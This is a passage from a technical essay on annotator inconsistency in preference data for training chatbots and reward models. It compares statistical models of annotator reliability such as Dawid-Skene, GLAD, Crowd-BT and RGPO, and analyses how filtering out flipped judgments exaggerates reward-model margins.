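| Keswani and colleagues | Pairs of kidney patients | Same session to two weeks | About 11% to 32%, depending on the pair |
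| Aydogan and Gao | Nearly tied lotteries | Same session | 29% |
| Veldwijk and colleagues | Lifestyle programs | Same questionnaire | About 13% |
| Laba and colleagues | Medications | Same survey | 23% |

The rates are not strictly comparable, because the tasks, the number of options and the gaps all differ. But most of these people had passed attention checks, had good work records or had volunteered, and they still changed roughly one answer in eight to one in three, so attentive people evidently flip often enough to matter.

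A company should treat a flip as a sign of carelessness only if careful annotators rarely flip, and the measured rates are mostly too high for that. Suppose 100 annotators each repeat 100 pairs. Ten of them click at random and flip on half the pairs, while the other 90 read carefully and flip on a quarter. The random clickers produce 500 flips and the careful annotators produce 2,250, so only 18% of the flips come from random clicking. That share would rise to 53% if careful annotators flipped on 5% of repeats, and to 85% if they flipped on 1%, the rate that Liu and colleagues mainly assume.

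By a rough estimate from Abercrombie and colleagues' figures, stable differences between annotators account for about 0.5% of the variation in whether a label stayed the same, and differences between texts account for about 8%. More than 90% remains. Part of that must come from texts that were difficult for one person and easy for another, and part from changes in mood or standards between the two dates. Much of it is probably unpredictable, because if someone has a 50% chance of flipping, we can't predict whether they will, even if we know everything about the person and the text.

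Removing either the least consistent annotators or the least stable texts would therefore have left most of this group's flips in place. If the differences between annotators and between texts both follow a bell curve, removing the least consistent quarter of the annotators would lower the flip rate on later repeats from about 26% to 25%. Removing the least stable quarter of the texts would lower it to about 22%. Removing annotators would help more in an unscreened workforce that includes some people who click at random.

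## How to separate careless annotators from close pairs statistically

A careless annotator and a careful one with close pairs can have the same self-consistency. In the formula from Liu and colleagues, an annotator who judges a share η of her pairs carefully, but still guesses on those with probability δ, gives the same answer on an expected η(1 − δ)/2 + 1/2 of repeats. Suppose Carla guesses on 30% of her pairs without reading them and judges the rest consistently (η = 0.7, δ = 0). Dev reads every pair carefully, but has to guess on 30% because they are close (η = 1, δ = 0.3). Both have an expected self-consistency of 85%, and more repeats of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise.

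The company can tell Dev and Carla apart by repeating pairs with wide margins. Dev has little reason to waver on these, so his self-consistency rises toward 100%. Carla's stays at 85%, as long as she skips easy pairs as often as hard ones. If Dev reaches 99% and the company allows up to three flips in 50 wide-margin repeats, Dev will fail about one time in 600 and Carla about 95% of the time.

### What a fixed pass mark costs

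Suppose a company ignores margins, repeats 20 pairs from each annotator's batch, and drops anyone with fewer than 16 matches. The table shows how often four kinds of annotator would fail this check, and how often they would fail if the company instead repeated 200 pairs and required 160 matches.

| Annotator | True self-consistency | Fails with 20 repeats | Fails with 200 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
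| Careful, ordinary pairs | 90% | 4% | Under 0.1% |
| Careful, closer pairs | 75% | 59% | 94% |
| Skips 30% of pairs, never wavers on the rest | 85% | 17% | 2% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

The test catches random clickers, but it also drops most careful annotators who are given close pairs and keeps most annotators who skip 30% of their work. A larger sample makes both errors more common, because the company is measuring the wrong quantity more precisely. The harm would be worst at a company that sends its hardest comparisons to its best annotators.

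The same problem affects whole datasets. Sun and colleagues calculated how often annotators pick the better of two responses when the responses' values follow a bell curve. If the annotators' sensitivity times the spread of the values is 1, they pick the better response 67.5% of the time. Doubling either the sensitivity or the spread raises this to 77.8%. So if a company's annotators become less consistent after it updates its chatbot, the company can't tell from that alone whether the annotators are working less carefully or the chatbot's responses have become more alike.

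### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979) faced a similar problem with patient records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to know how often each observer made mistakes when nobody knew the patient's true answer.

Dawid and Skene's model gives each observer a table of error rates. For an annotator choosing between responses A and B, the table lists how often she picks each one when A is truly better and when B is. They estimated the tables with expectation-maximization (EM), which can start from a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. EM then estimates each annotator's error rates from those answers, uses the error rates to revise the answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

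A reliable annotator can then outweigh several unreliable ones. Suppose an annotator who is right 90% of the time picks A, and two who are right 60% of the time pick B. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is better. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, A now has an 80% chance of being the better response, even though most of the annotators picked B.

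It may seem circular to estimate accuracy from answers that themselves depend on accuracy. The procedure works because annotators who judge the same pairs agree more often when they are more accurate. Let u be twice an annotator's accuracy minus one, so that u is 0 for a random clicker and 1 for someone who is always right. If two annotators make their mistakes independently, and are equally accurate whichever response is better, then

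expected agreement between them = (1 + u₁u₂)/2

Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%. The products of their u values are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying 0.48 by 0.16 and dividing by 0.12 gives u₁² = 0.64, so annotator 1 is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for annotator 2 and 60% for annotator 3. (It assumes that most annotators do better than chance, because if all three always gave the opposite answer, they would agree just as often.)

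This is why annotators must label some of the same pairs. Without pairs in common, there is no agreement rate, so a company that has only one person label each pair can't use the method. Two annotators who share pairs still aren't enough, because you can't work out two accuracies from one agreement rate.

Dawid and Skene's model does not account for difficulty, because it assumes each annotator's error table is the same for every pair. An annotator who is right on 95% of pairs with a wide gap in quality and 60% of pairs with a narrow one will appear 88% accurate if four-fifths of her pairs have a wide gap, but only 67% if one-fifth do.

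### Adding the difficulty of each item

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added difficulty in 2009. They were labeling images, and their model, GLAD, estimates three things together: the true label of each image, the ability of each labeler, and the difficulty of each image. With a for ability and 1/b for difficulty,

probability of a correct label = 1 / (1 + exp(−a·b))

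This is the same formula as for sensitivity and margin, with b as the size of the margin. The table shows the accuracy of two annotators, one with twice the ability of the other.

| Ability | Wide pair (b = 1.5) | Narrow pair (b = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| a = 2 | 95% | 65% |
| a = 1 | 82% | 57% |

If the more able annotator judges only narrow pairs and the less able one judges only wide pairs, the first will be 65% accurate and the second 82%, so the company will rank the less able one higher. If they judge the same pairs, the more able annotator will be more accurate on both narrow and wide ones.

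Whitehill and colleagues tested whether modeling difficulty helps by simulating 50 labelers and 1,000 images. Every labeler was right on the easy half of the images. On the hard half, good labelers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD chose the wrong label for 4.5% of images, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's method and 11.2% for a majority vote.

The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labelers as 25 to 1, which is probably reversed. With 48 good labelers out of 50, a majority vote would almost never be wrong. With two good labelers and 48 bad ones, it would be wrong on about 10% of images, which is close to the reported figure.

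If so, the simulation shows how ignoring image difficulty hides labelers' expertise. Averaged over all images, good labelers are 97.5% accurate and bad ones 77%. In a vote weighted by those averages, one good labeler counts the same as three bad ones. On the hard images, where the labelers differ, one good labeler should count the same as 18 bad ones.

GLAD also did better than a majority vote on real photographs. Twenty crowdworkers judged whether the smiles in 160 photos showed real enjoyment, which involves a muscle around the eyes. GLAD's labels matched those of two experts on 78% of photos, compared with 72% for the majority vote, a difference of ten photos. Preferences have no correct answer comparable to whether a muscle is active, so on preference data GLAD's "ability" would mean how well an annotator predicts the choice that the group seems to favor.

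### Comparing responses through shared scores

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, adapted the Bradley-Terry model to annotators of varying quality. Their model, Crowd-BT, keeps the score for each item and adds a number q for each annotator, the probability that she agrees with the true preference. If p is the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B, then

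probability that the annotator chooses A = q·p + (1 − q)(1 − p)

Chen and colleagues call this number η, which is different from Liu and colleagues' η. Carla judges 70% of her pairs carefully and guesses right on half of the rest, so her q is 0.85.

When the margin is very wide, p is close to 1 and the annotator picks the better response with probability about q. When the two responses are tied, she picks each half the time, whatever her q is. Her quality therefore shows in her choices on wide pairs, and inconsistent choices on close pairs don't lower her estimated q.

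Pairs with very wide margins also help distinguish skipping from weak sensitivity. Suppose Carla has a sensitivity of 1 on the pairs she reads, while another annotator reads every pair but has a sensitivity of only 0.41. At a margin of 4, both choose the better response about 84% of the time. At a margin of 8, the other annotator reaches 96%, while Carla reaches only 85%.

Crowd-BT needs comparisons that link the items together. If A beat B in the only comparison involving either of them, the model can always fit the data better by raising A's score further. Chen and colleagues prevent this by adding an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item. This keeps the scores finite but adds no information about how close A and B are.

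Preference datasets consist mostly of such isolated pairs. A company could learn how close each pair is by having several people judge it or by using scores from a reward model, which can learn from similar responses to other prompts. But a reward model's margin may not match the annotator's, and if the company trained the model on careless labels, its margins will reflect them.

For Crowd-BT, Chen and colleagues also assume that an annotator never flips between preferring A to B and preferring B to A, so a company that repeats pairs would have to enter each repeat as a separate judgment.

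### Giving each annotator a slope

Hierarchical Bradley-Terry models give each annotator her own sensitivity, or slope, while assuming that most annotators are fairly similar. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, used one to combine the opinions of eight clinicians. The clinicians rated five possible answers to each of 57 psychiatric questions, which the team had deliberately written to have more than one defensible answer. The researchers turned each set of ratings into comparisons between answers and modeled them as

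probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g + s·d)))

Here s is the clinician's slope, d is the margin and g is an offset that shifts the choice regardless of the margin. For annotators who compare two responses side by side, an offset could represent a habit of picking the left one.

Like Shejole and colleagues, Lamparth and colleagues had to fix the scale of their model. They added a penalty that pulls each slope toward 1 and each offset toward 0, and kept every slope between 0.5 and 2. That range is reasonable for eight committed experts, and they report that removing the limits made no significant difference. But an annotator who clicks at random has a slope of 0, so a company that copied these limits would overestimate the sensitivity of such annotators.

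The model seemed to recover sensible rankings. It always placed the answer that the question's writer thought best among the top three, whereas an ordinary Bradley-Terry model ranked that answer last at least once. Lamparth and colleagues admit that this is not an ideal test, since the writer's choice is just another opinion. They also kept the questions on which the clinicians disagreed most, because dropping those questions might have removed the ambiguity they wanted to study.

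All four models compare annotators with a shared answer or a shared set of scores, so they can rate an annotator with unusual taste as poorly as a careless one. Suppose two annotators each agree with the group's choice only 60% of the time. Any of these models would rate both as poor. But if one reverses their choice on 48% of repeated pairs and the other on 5%, the second has firm preferences that differ from the group's. To separate ability from difficulty, a company therefore needs several annotators to judge the same pairs. It also needs each annotator to judge some pairs more than once, to separate noise from taste.

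Some existing datasets contain repeated judgments by the same annotator, which could help. Lamparth and colleagues collected 657 sets of ratings from eight clinicians on 57 questions. One set per clinician per question would make only 456, so at least 201 were repeats, though the patient's gender may have changed between showings. Whitehill and colleagues collected 3,572 labels from 20 crowdworkers on 160 photos, so at least 372 were repeats. Both papers' models treat a repeat like any other judgment.

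### RGPO, a method for training chatbots

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* applies Dawid and Skene's approach to chatbot training. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), relies on agreement between annotators rather than repeated judgments by the same annotator.

RGPO first reduces each judgment to A, B or tie. It then uses EM to estimate the true answer for each pair and a three-by-three error table for each annotator. An annotator's reliability score is the average of three rates: how often she says A when A is the true answer, B when B is, and "tie" when the pair is a tie.

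RGPO drops the pairs that it classifies as ties and gives the others a weight. The weight is higher when the annotators who picked a side agree, and reliable annotators count for more. By the published formula, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair gets 0.5, so a split pair still counts for more than half as much as a unanimous one. (An appendix mentions normalizing the weights, which might widen this gap.)

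The researchers tested RGPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and with two related methods, SimPO and IPO. They trained two small open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on MultiPref (10,461 pairs with about four judgments each, from 227 annotators) and the HelpSteer2 disagreement collection (11,824 pairs). For comparison, they trained the same models on labels made by counting all annotators equally, again without ties.

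They measured how often an AI judge preferred each trained model's answers to those of a version of GPT-4, on two sets of test questions. The table lists Llama's win rates with ordinary training first, then with RGPO.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 36.9% |
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6% → 38.3% | 43.7% → 46.6% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5% → 63.3% | 36.1% → 37.6% |
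| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0% → 42.9% | 51.9% → 53.1% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8% → 31.8% | 35.0% → 36.7% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6% → 40.3% | 6.1% → 26.1% |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7% → 38.8% | 40.0% → 41.8% |

The paper makes 36 comparisons, including those with Qwen and those using win rates without a length adjustment. RGPO did better in 32 of them, and 15 of those improvements were statistically significant. Ten of the 15 involved SimPO, which had performed very badly on HelpSteer2. RGPO recovered much of the lost performance, but the result on Arena-Hard was still worse than no training. For DPO and IPO, the gains were mostly between zero and three percentage points. The paper lists only one random seed, so another training run might give somewhat different numbers.

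Much of the improvement may come from dropping close pairs. RGPO classified 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% when all annotators counted equally. That left 7,424 pairs for training instead of 9,177, or 19% fewer. The researchers credit RGPO with making training more efficient, but the time per pass through the data fell by about 19%, as expected with 19% fewer pairs.

The researchers also tested RGPO with parts removed, using Llama and DPO on MultiPref. Without the weights, RGPO kept between half and 70% of its advantage over ordinary DPO, depending on the measure. Without the reliability estimates, it did about as well as ordinary DPO. So the first stage matters most, but that stage both corrects labels and drops extra ties, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

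They did try one simpler filter, which removed judgments that annotators had marked as "not confident" or a "random guess". It did slightly worse than RGPO on all three measures. But it removed only 4% of the judgments, so the comparison doesn't show that RGPO would beat a simple filter that dropped as many pairs as RGPO does.

### Does RGPO account for difficulty?

RGPO's reliability scores only partly account for the difficulty of each comparison, although the paper claims that they do and that an annotator with many ambiguous pairs therefore "will not be unfairly penalized". In RGPO's error tables, an annotator's chance of making a mistake depends on whether the true answer is A, B or a tie. If the true answer is A, the model assigns the same error rate whether A is slightly better or far better.

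Suppose two equally careful annotators each choose the better response on 95% of wide pairs and 65% of narrow ones, and say "tie" on half of the true ties. Four-fifths of the first annotator's pairs with a winner are wide, so her accuracy on those with a winner is 89% and her reliability score is (0.89 + 0.89 + 0.50)/3 = 0.76. Only one-fifth of the second annotator's are wide, so her accuracy is 71% and her score is 0.64. Most annotators in MultiPref score between 0.5 and 0.8, so a gap of 0.12 is large.

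If RGPO classified all the narrow pairs as ties, most of this gap would disappear, because both annotators would be 95% accurate on the remaining pairs. The tie label therefore accounts for some of the difficulty, but any narrow pair that RGPO classifies as A or B still counts against whoever judged it. We can't tell from the training results how often this happens, because dropping close pairs might improve a chatbot even if the reliability scores were unfair.

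A low score may also come partly from a reluctance to answer "tie". An annotator who always names the right winner but never answers "tie" scores (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67, which is close to the MultiPref mean of 0.646.

We can learn even less about individual people from the HelpSteer2 scores, because the dataset doesn't identify its annotators. The researchers treated all the ratings in the same position in the list as one annotator's. The six positions had reliability scores from 0.479 to 0.699 and different rating habits, which the researchers take as a sign that the positions carry useful information. But that information could be about the pairs rather than the people. If a company asks for extra ratings only when the first few disagree, for example, the later positions will contain harder pairs and look less reliable.

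### Designing the repeats

A company can avoid much of this difficulty when it collects the data. It should first assign pairs to annotators at random, at least within each language or specialty, so that nobody systematically gets closer pairs.

The company should also give every annotator the same set of repeats, because with random assignment some will get more narrow pairs than others. Suppose half of all pairs are wide, with a self-consistency of 99%, and half are narrow, with a self-consistency of 60%. If each annotator repeated 20 randomly chosen pairs, the differing mix of pairs alone would make the expected self-consistency of equally careful annotators vary with a standard deviation of about four percentage points. A shared set removes this variation, so the company can compare annotators with each other on the same pairs instead of using a fixed pass mark.

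The set should include a range of margins. The widest pairs are best for detecting people who skip. Pairs that a careful annotator would get right about 92% of the time are best for measuring sensitivity. Under the logistic formula, each judgment of such a pair gives about 11 times as much information about sensitivity as a judgment of a pair she would get right 60% of the time. The company still needs some narrow pairs to find out how often careful people flip on them. Chen and colleagues face a similar trade-off in choosing what to label next, because pairs with a confident answer are useful for checking annotators, while uncertain pairs give the model more information about the ranking.

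To find wide pairs, a company can follow Chen and colleagues' suggestion and treat a pair as having a known answer if more than ten annotators have judged it and at least 90% of them agree. This measures agreement between annotators, not self-consistency, so a few of these pairs will still be close for some people. The company should not use the pairs to test the annotators who helped choose them. Like check questions, the wide pairs should resemble the rest of the batch.

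The company can then read the flips together with agreement between annotators:

| Flips on wide pairs | Flips on narrow pairs | Agreement with others on wide pairs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Many | High | Careful work on close pairs |
| Many | Many | Low | Skipping or random clicking |
| Few | Few | Low | Unusual but firm taste, or a fixed rule |
| Few | Few | High | Firm preferences, or memory of the first answers |

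An annotator with unusual taste and one who always picks the longer response look the same in this table. The company can check whether length or position predicts nearly all of an annotator's choices, although someone might sincerely prefer longer responses. It can also reduce the effect of memory by waiting several days before showing a pair again.

How well the test works depends on how rarely careful people flip on wide pairs, which a company should measure before it sets a limit. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, people flipped about 11% of the time even on the most stable comparison. If careful annotators do the same, someone who also skips 30% of pairs will flip on about 23%. With 50 wide repeats and a limit of eight flips, 9% of careful annotators would fail and 17% of the skippers would pass. Giving everyone who fails a second test with 50 new pairs would cut the share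 of careful annotators who fail to about 1%, but raise the share of skippers who pass to 31%.

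## What consistency filtering does to a reward model

A company that repeats pairs will find that even its best annotators sometimes flip their answers. The simplest response is to drop those pairs and train the reward model only on pairs that got the same answer twice. The remaining labels make people look more certain than they are, even though the filter seems cautious because every label it keeps has passed a check.

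### Why matching answers exaggerate preferences

Suppose an annotator chooses response A over response B with probability p, and her two judgments of the pair are independent. She chooses A twice with probability p² and B twice with probability (1 − p)². The company keeps the pair in both cases, so

probability that the pair survives = p² + (1 − p)²

odds that a surviving label favors A = p² / (1 − p)² = (p / (1 − p))²

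Before the filter, the odds were p/(1 − p). The filter squares them, which doubles their logarithm, the *log-odds*.

| Probability of choosing A (p) | Pairs that survive | Surviving labels that favor A | Log-odds before | Log-odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 52% | 69% | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 68% | 94% | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 99% | 2.20 | 4.39 |

The extra certainty comes from removing equal numbers of votes from both sides. Suppose 100 annotators judge a pair twice, and each chooses A 60% of the time. They cast about 120 votes for A and 80 for B. About 48 annotators flip, each casting one vote for A and one for B. Dropping their votes leaves 72 for A and 32 for B. A still leads by 40 votes, but its share has risen from 60% to 69%.

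A stricter filter exaggerates the preference more. If the company requires three matching answers, the log-odds triple. At p = 0.6, only 28% of pairs remain, and 77% of their labels favor A.

The filter also changes which pairs the reward model learns from. If half of the pairs have p = 0.6 and half have p = 0.9, the closer pairs will make up 39% of those the filter keeps.

A company can avoid both effects by keeping every pair and recording each flip as a soft label of 0.5. If it labels two choices of A as 1 and two choices of B as 0, the average label is p² + ½·2p(1 − p) = p, where p is the probability of choosing A.

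### The ranking survives but the scale doubles

In the Bradley-Terry model with a sensitivity of 1, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the margin between their scores. Suppose the model is correctly specified, meaning that some set of scores gives every pair its true probability. Then, with enough data, a reward model trained on the filtered labels ranks all the responses as it would have without the filter, but every margin is twice as large.

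This matters when the company uses the scores to train its chatbot. Training usually rewards high scores and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the size of the penalty and r is a response's score, ideal training multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant. Doubling r therefore has the same effect as halving β. Suppose the chatbot starts out giving A and B equally often, the true margin is 0.41, and β is 0.5. The trained chatbot would choose A over B 69% of the time if the reward model learned from unfiltered labels, and 84% of the time if it learned from filtered ones.

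A company that sets β by trial and error may cancel this out without noticing, but one that keeps its old β will push the chatbot harder toward whatever the reward model favors, including its mistakes. The same happens in DPO, which has no separate reward model but has its own β.

Filtering is more likely to change the ranking when people disagree with each other on some pairs and are individually undecided on others. Suppose every annotator chooses A over B 60% of the time, while 65% of annotators firmly prefer a third response, C, to B and the other 35% firmly prefer B. Nobody compares A with C. Before the filter, A leads B by 0.41 in reward and C leads B by 0.62, so the reward model ranks C above A. The filter doubles A's lead to 0.81 but doesn't change C's, because people with firm preferences give the same answer each time. The reward model now ranks A above C.

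### How many careless labels the filter removes

The benefit of filtering depends on how close the two responses in each pair are. Suppose an annotator clicks at random both times on 20% of pairs and judges the rest carefully. The filter keeps half of the random pairs. If careful judgments favor the better response with probability 0.95, it keeps about 90% of the careful pairs. Carefully judged pairs then rise from 80% to 88% of the data.

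| Careful judgments favor the better response | Pairs kept | Careful share after the filter | Labels that favor the better response, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 82% | 88% | 86% → 94% |
| 80% of the time | 64% | 84% | 74% → 87% |
| 60% of the time | 52% | 81% | 58% → 66% |

On the clearest pairs, the filter does almost as well as removing exactly the random clicks, which would leave 80% of the pairs, with 95% of their labels favoring the better response. On the closest pairs, the company discards nearly half of its data and barely changes the share of careful labels. The remaining labels favor the better response more often than before, at 66%, but careful annotators would favor it only 60% of the time, so most of the increase overstates their preference.

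Consistency filtering increases the share of labels from annotators who follow a fixed rule. Suppose 10% of labels come from people who always pick the longer response, 20% from people who click at random and 70% from careful annotators. The filter keeps every label from the rule-followers. Their share of the remaining labels rises to 12% if careful annotators choose the better response 95% of the time, and to 18% if they do so 60% of the time.

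Repeats also cost money. With a budget for 10,000 judgments, a company could label 10,000 pairs once or 5,000 pairs twice. If half of the pairs have p = 0.6 and half have p = 0.9, about 3,350 of the 5,000 will pass the filter. The filtered labels have to be good enough to make up for training on about a third as many pairs.

### Wrong labels and close calls

The direct way to test this filter is to have people judge many pairs twice, train one reward model on all the judgments and another on only the matching ones, and compare the two. None of the experiments below did that. Ghafouri and colleagues reported that filtering changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts but left open whether it would improve a reward model. RGPO's modest gains came from using agreement between annotators. Other researchers have filtered on AI models' opinions or on gaps between AI-assigned ratings. Whether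 their results apply to pairs on which people reverse their own judgments depends on what was wrong with the pairs the researchers removed.

The largest of these efforts corrected labels as well as dropping them. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people checked labels under a strict protocol, and AI judges labeled similar pairs using the human-checked ones as examples. The second stage used only models and covered tens of millions of pairs whose original labels did not come from people. The team kept a pair when two reward models, one trained solely on human-checked pairs, agreed with its recorded label, and sent some of the mismatches to AI judges. The filter therefore measured agreement between a label and several models, not anyone's self-consistency.

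In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the team's starting reward model, while adding filtered pairs improved it steadily. The final model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven tests. The best earlier open reward model in the comparison averaged 73.8, although it was almost nine times as large.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues then swapped the winner and loser in discarded pairs and added the pairs back, and the average rose to 88.6. If the discarded pairs had been near-ties, swapping their labels should have made little difference, because either label would have been about equally correct. The improvement suggests that many of the original labels were wrong. A consistency filter would miss such errors whenever the annotator, human or AI, would repeat the mistake.

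In the project's closest equivalent to a self-consistency check, the team asked each AI judge about a pair several times, took its most common answer, and combined the answers of different judges. Filtering on the result improved the reward model by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human checking helped much more, but only when annotators had guidance or tools. In a separate comparison, annotators who saw just the conversation and the two responses raised the average score from 71.0 to 71.4. Annotators with notes on what to look for raised it to 72.1, and those following the full protocol, with search engines and other tools, raised it to 74.2. Showing an annotator the same pair again doesn't provide any of this extra information.

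A mathematical argument for clear preferences comes from Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*. They study *regret*, the value lost by choosing the response that the reward model scores highest instead of the one that is truly best. They prove that regret is at most a constant times

(squared error of the scores)^(1/(3 − 2α))

where α runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when fewer prompts have a close contest for the best response. With a squared error of 0.01, and leaving the constant aside, the bound is 0.22 when α = 0, 0.10 when α = 0.5 and close to 0.01 as α approaches 1. The reason is that a small error in the scores changes the choice only when the top responses are nearly tied.

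The theorem compares problems in which clear preferences are common with problems in which they are rare, so it doesn't show that a company should delete close pairs. Deleting the close pairs about carpet stains from the training data won't make the choice between two cleaning methods any clearer when a user asks about it.

Luo and colleagues also ran a simulation, and they suggest from the results that filtering out ambiguous samples may be necessary. They generated 16,384 training comparisons from a known reward function and replaced the preference probabilities of 10% to 80% of them with random numbers between 0.4 and 0.6. Regret on clean test data rose as they replaced more. But they replaced the probabilities regardless of the true margin, so a pair with an obvious winner could receive what was almost a coin-flip label. The simulation is a good model of an annotator who isn't reading,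 but not of a near-tie, where a probability close to one half would be correct. They also compared corrupted datasets with clean ones of the same size, whereas filtering would leave a smaller dataset.

### Dropping the pairs that a model gets wrong

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for filtering on chatbots trained with DPO. To measure how difficult each pair is, the team split a dataset in half, trained a model on each half, and tested it on the other half. They repeated this three times with different splits and averaged each pair's loss, which is −log σ(margin), with the margin computed from the trained model. They call the pairs with the highest average loss difficult.

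Loss is highest on pairs where the model scores the response labeled as the loser well above the other, not on near-ties. An exact tie in the model's scores has a loss of 0.69, and the loss is higher only when the labeled loser scores higher. If the model's ranking matches 70% of the labels, the half of the dataset with the highest loss consists of the 30% of pairs that don't match and the 20% that match by the smallest margins. That half can include close calls, wrong labels and preferences that the model failed to learn.

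Gao and colleagues trained chatbots on all of UltraFeedback and on only its easier half, then had an AI judge compare them with GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, one of the two test sets from the RGPO experiments. Using only the easier half raised a Mistral model's win rate from 12.5% to 28.9% and a Llama model's from 15.5% to 25.3%. Both models also improved on Arena-Hard, the other test set. The team had chosen to keep 50% after looking at results on the AlpacaEval 2 questions, so the gains on that set may be somewhat inflated.

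They argue that the difficult pairs were not mainly labeling errors, because performance didn't recover when they swapped the labels of the most difficult 40% of a smaller dataset. This test rules out only the possibility that nearly all of those labels were wrong. If 40% of the swapped labels had been wrong, for example, swapping them all would have left 60% wrong. Swapping only the labels that conflicted with a separate reward model's scores raised the two win rates by about half a point each. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had more success with swapped labels, perhaps because they had human-checked data to help them find the wrong ones.

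A larger model could use more of the difficult pairs. On the smaller dataset, the best share to keep was 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion. These figures are approximate because they come from curves fitted to ten runs per model. If the labels on the difficult pairs had been random, a larger model would have had nothing more to learn from them, so some pairs must have contained a real preference that the smaller model couldn't pick up. A company that uses a small model to choose its training data may therefore discard pairs that its larger model could use.

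### Close pairs and the choice of training method

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) defend close pairs in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, but they measure difficulty differently. They count a pair as difficult when an AI gave the two responses similar ratings. This is closer to the idea of a margin, though the ratings come from an AI and no person judged anything twice.

They first confirmed that close pairs are bad for DPO by dividing UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap and training a Llama model on 5,000 pairs from each. The model did worse as the gap narrowed. One possible cause is *likelihood displacement*, in which DPO makes both responses less likely, including the preferred one. DPO trains the model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the other, and this can happen while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. Similar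 responses seem especially prone to this. A reward model doesn't have this problem because it scores responses rather than generating them, so the harm from close pairs in DPO is a poor guide to their effect on a reward model.

Pang and colleagues then trained with DPO on the pairs whose ratings differed by at least 0.5. For the 7,387 closer pairs, they used *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model to imitate the preferred response without using the other one. On AlpacaEval 2, this method had a length-adjusted win rate of 14.4%, against 9.4% for ordinary DPO, and it also did better than dropping the closer pairs. On Arena-Hard, however, the same Llama model scored below ordinary DPO on both reported measures (16.6% against 20.4%, and 26.3% against 31.2%).

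This shows that the close pairs contained useful text, but it doesn't show that the judgments about them were useful. If two responses are almost equally good, imitating the loser should help nearly as much as imitating the winner. A reward model can learn only from the comparison, so it can't benefit this way. When the team raised the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5, so that more pairs counted as close, the adjusted win rate fell to 3.8%. Pairs with moderate gaps may have been useful as comparisons, or the model may have had too much imitation and too little DPO.

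The same team also tested the filter from *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. The table compares the team's AlpacaEval 2 results with that paper's, listing ordinary DPO first and filtered DPO second. Both teams trained on UltraFeedback but used different AI judges.

| Team and starting model | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Mistral | 12.5% → 28.9% | 15.1% → 27.1% |
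| Gao and colleagues, Llama | 15.5% → 25.3% | 18.2% → 24.9% |
| Pang and colleagues, Mistral | 4.7% → 5.5% | 5.1% → 3.9% |
| Pang and colleagues, Llama | 16.8% → 30.4% | 9.4% → 8.9% |

In the second team's runs, the filter's advantage disappeared after the adjustment for length. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favor longer responses, although in their own results it stayed well ahead after the adjustment. The second team was testing the filter as a rival to its own method and may not have found the filter's best settings. Still, the original gains depend on the setup, which matters if they are cited as a reason to drop inconsistent judgments.

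### Whether reward models reflect close calls at all

The doubling result assumes a reward model that learns the right probability for every pair. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how far real reward models are from this. Annotators' preferences conflicted on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, the two datasets from the RGPO experiments. The researchers attribute most of these conflicts to differences in taste, such as how long an answer should be, and to prompts with more than one reasonable interpretation.

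Researchers trained reward models in two ways, once on the majority label for each pair and once on every annotator's label. Taking the majority discards dissenting votes, much as a consistency filter discards flips, and it had a similar effect. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, the model trained on every label gave its preferred response an average probability of 0.67, compared with 0.79 for the model trained on majority labels. In log-odds, that is a rise from 0.71 to 1.32, or nearly double. Yet the two models predicted individual annotators' choices about equally well, at 64.8% and 66.3%. On HelpSteer2, majority labels raised the log-odds by only about 16%.

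This is some evidence that discarding dissenting judgments stretches the scale of a reward model's scores but mostly preserves their ranking, as the derivation predicts for discarded flips. The evidence is indirect because the dissent was between people rather than within one person's judgments. It is also approximate because the log-odds was calculated from an average probability.

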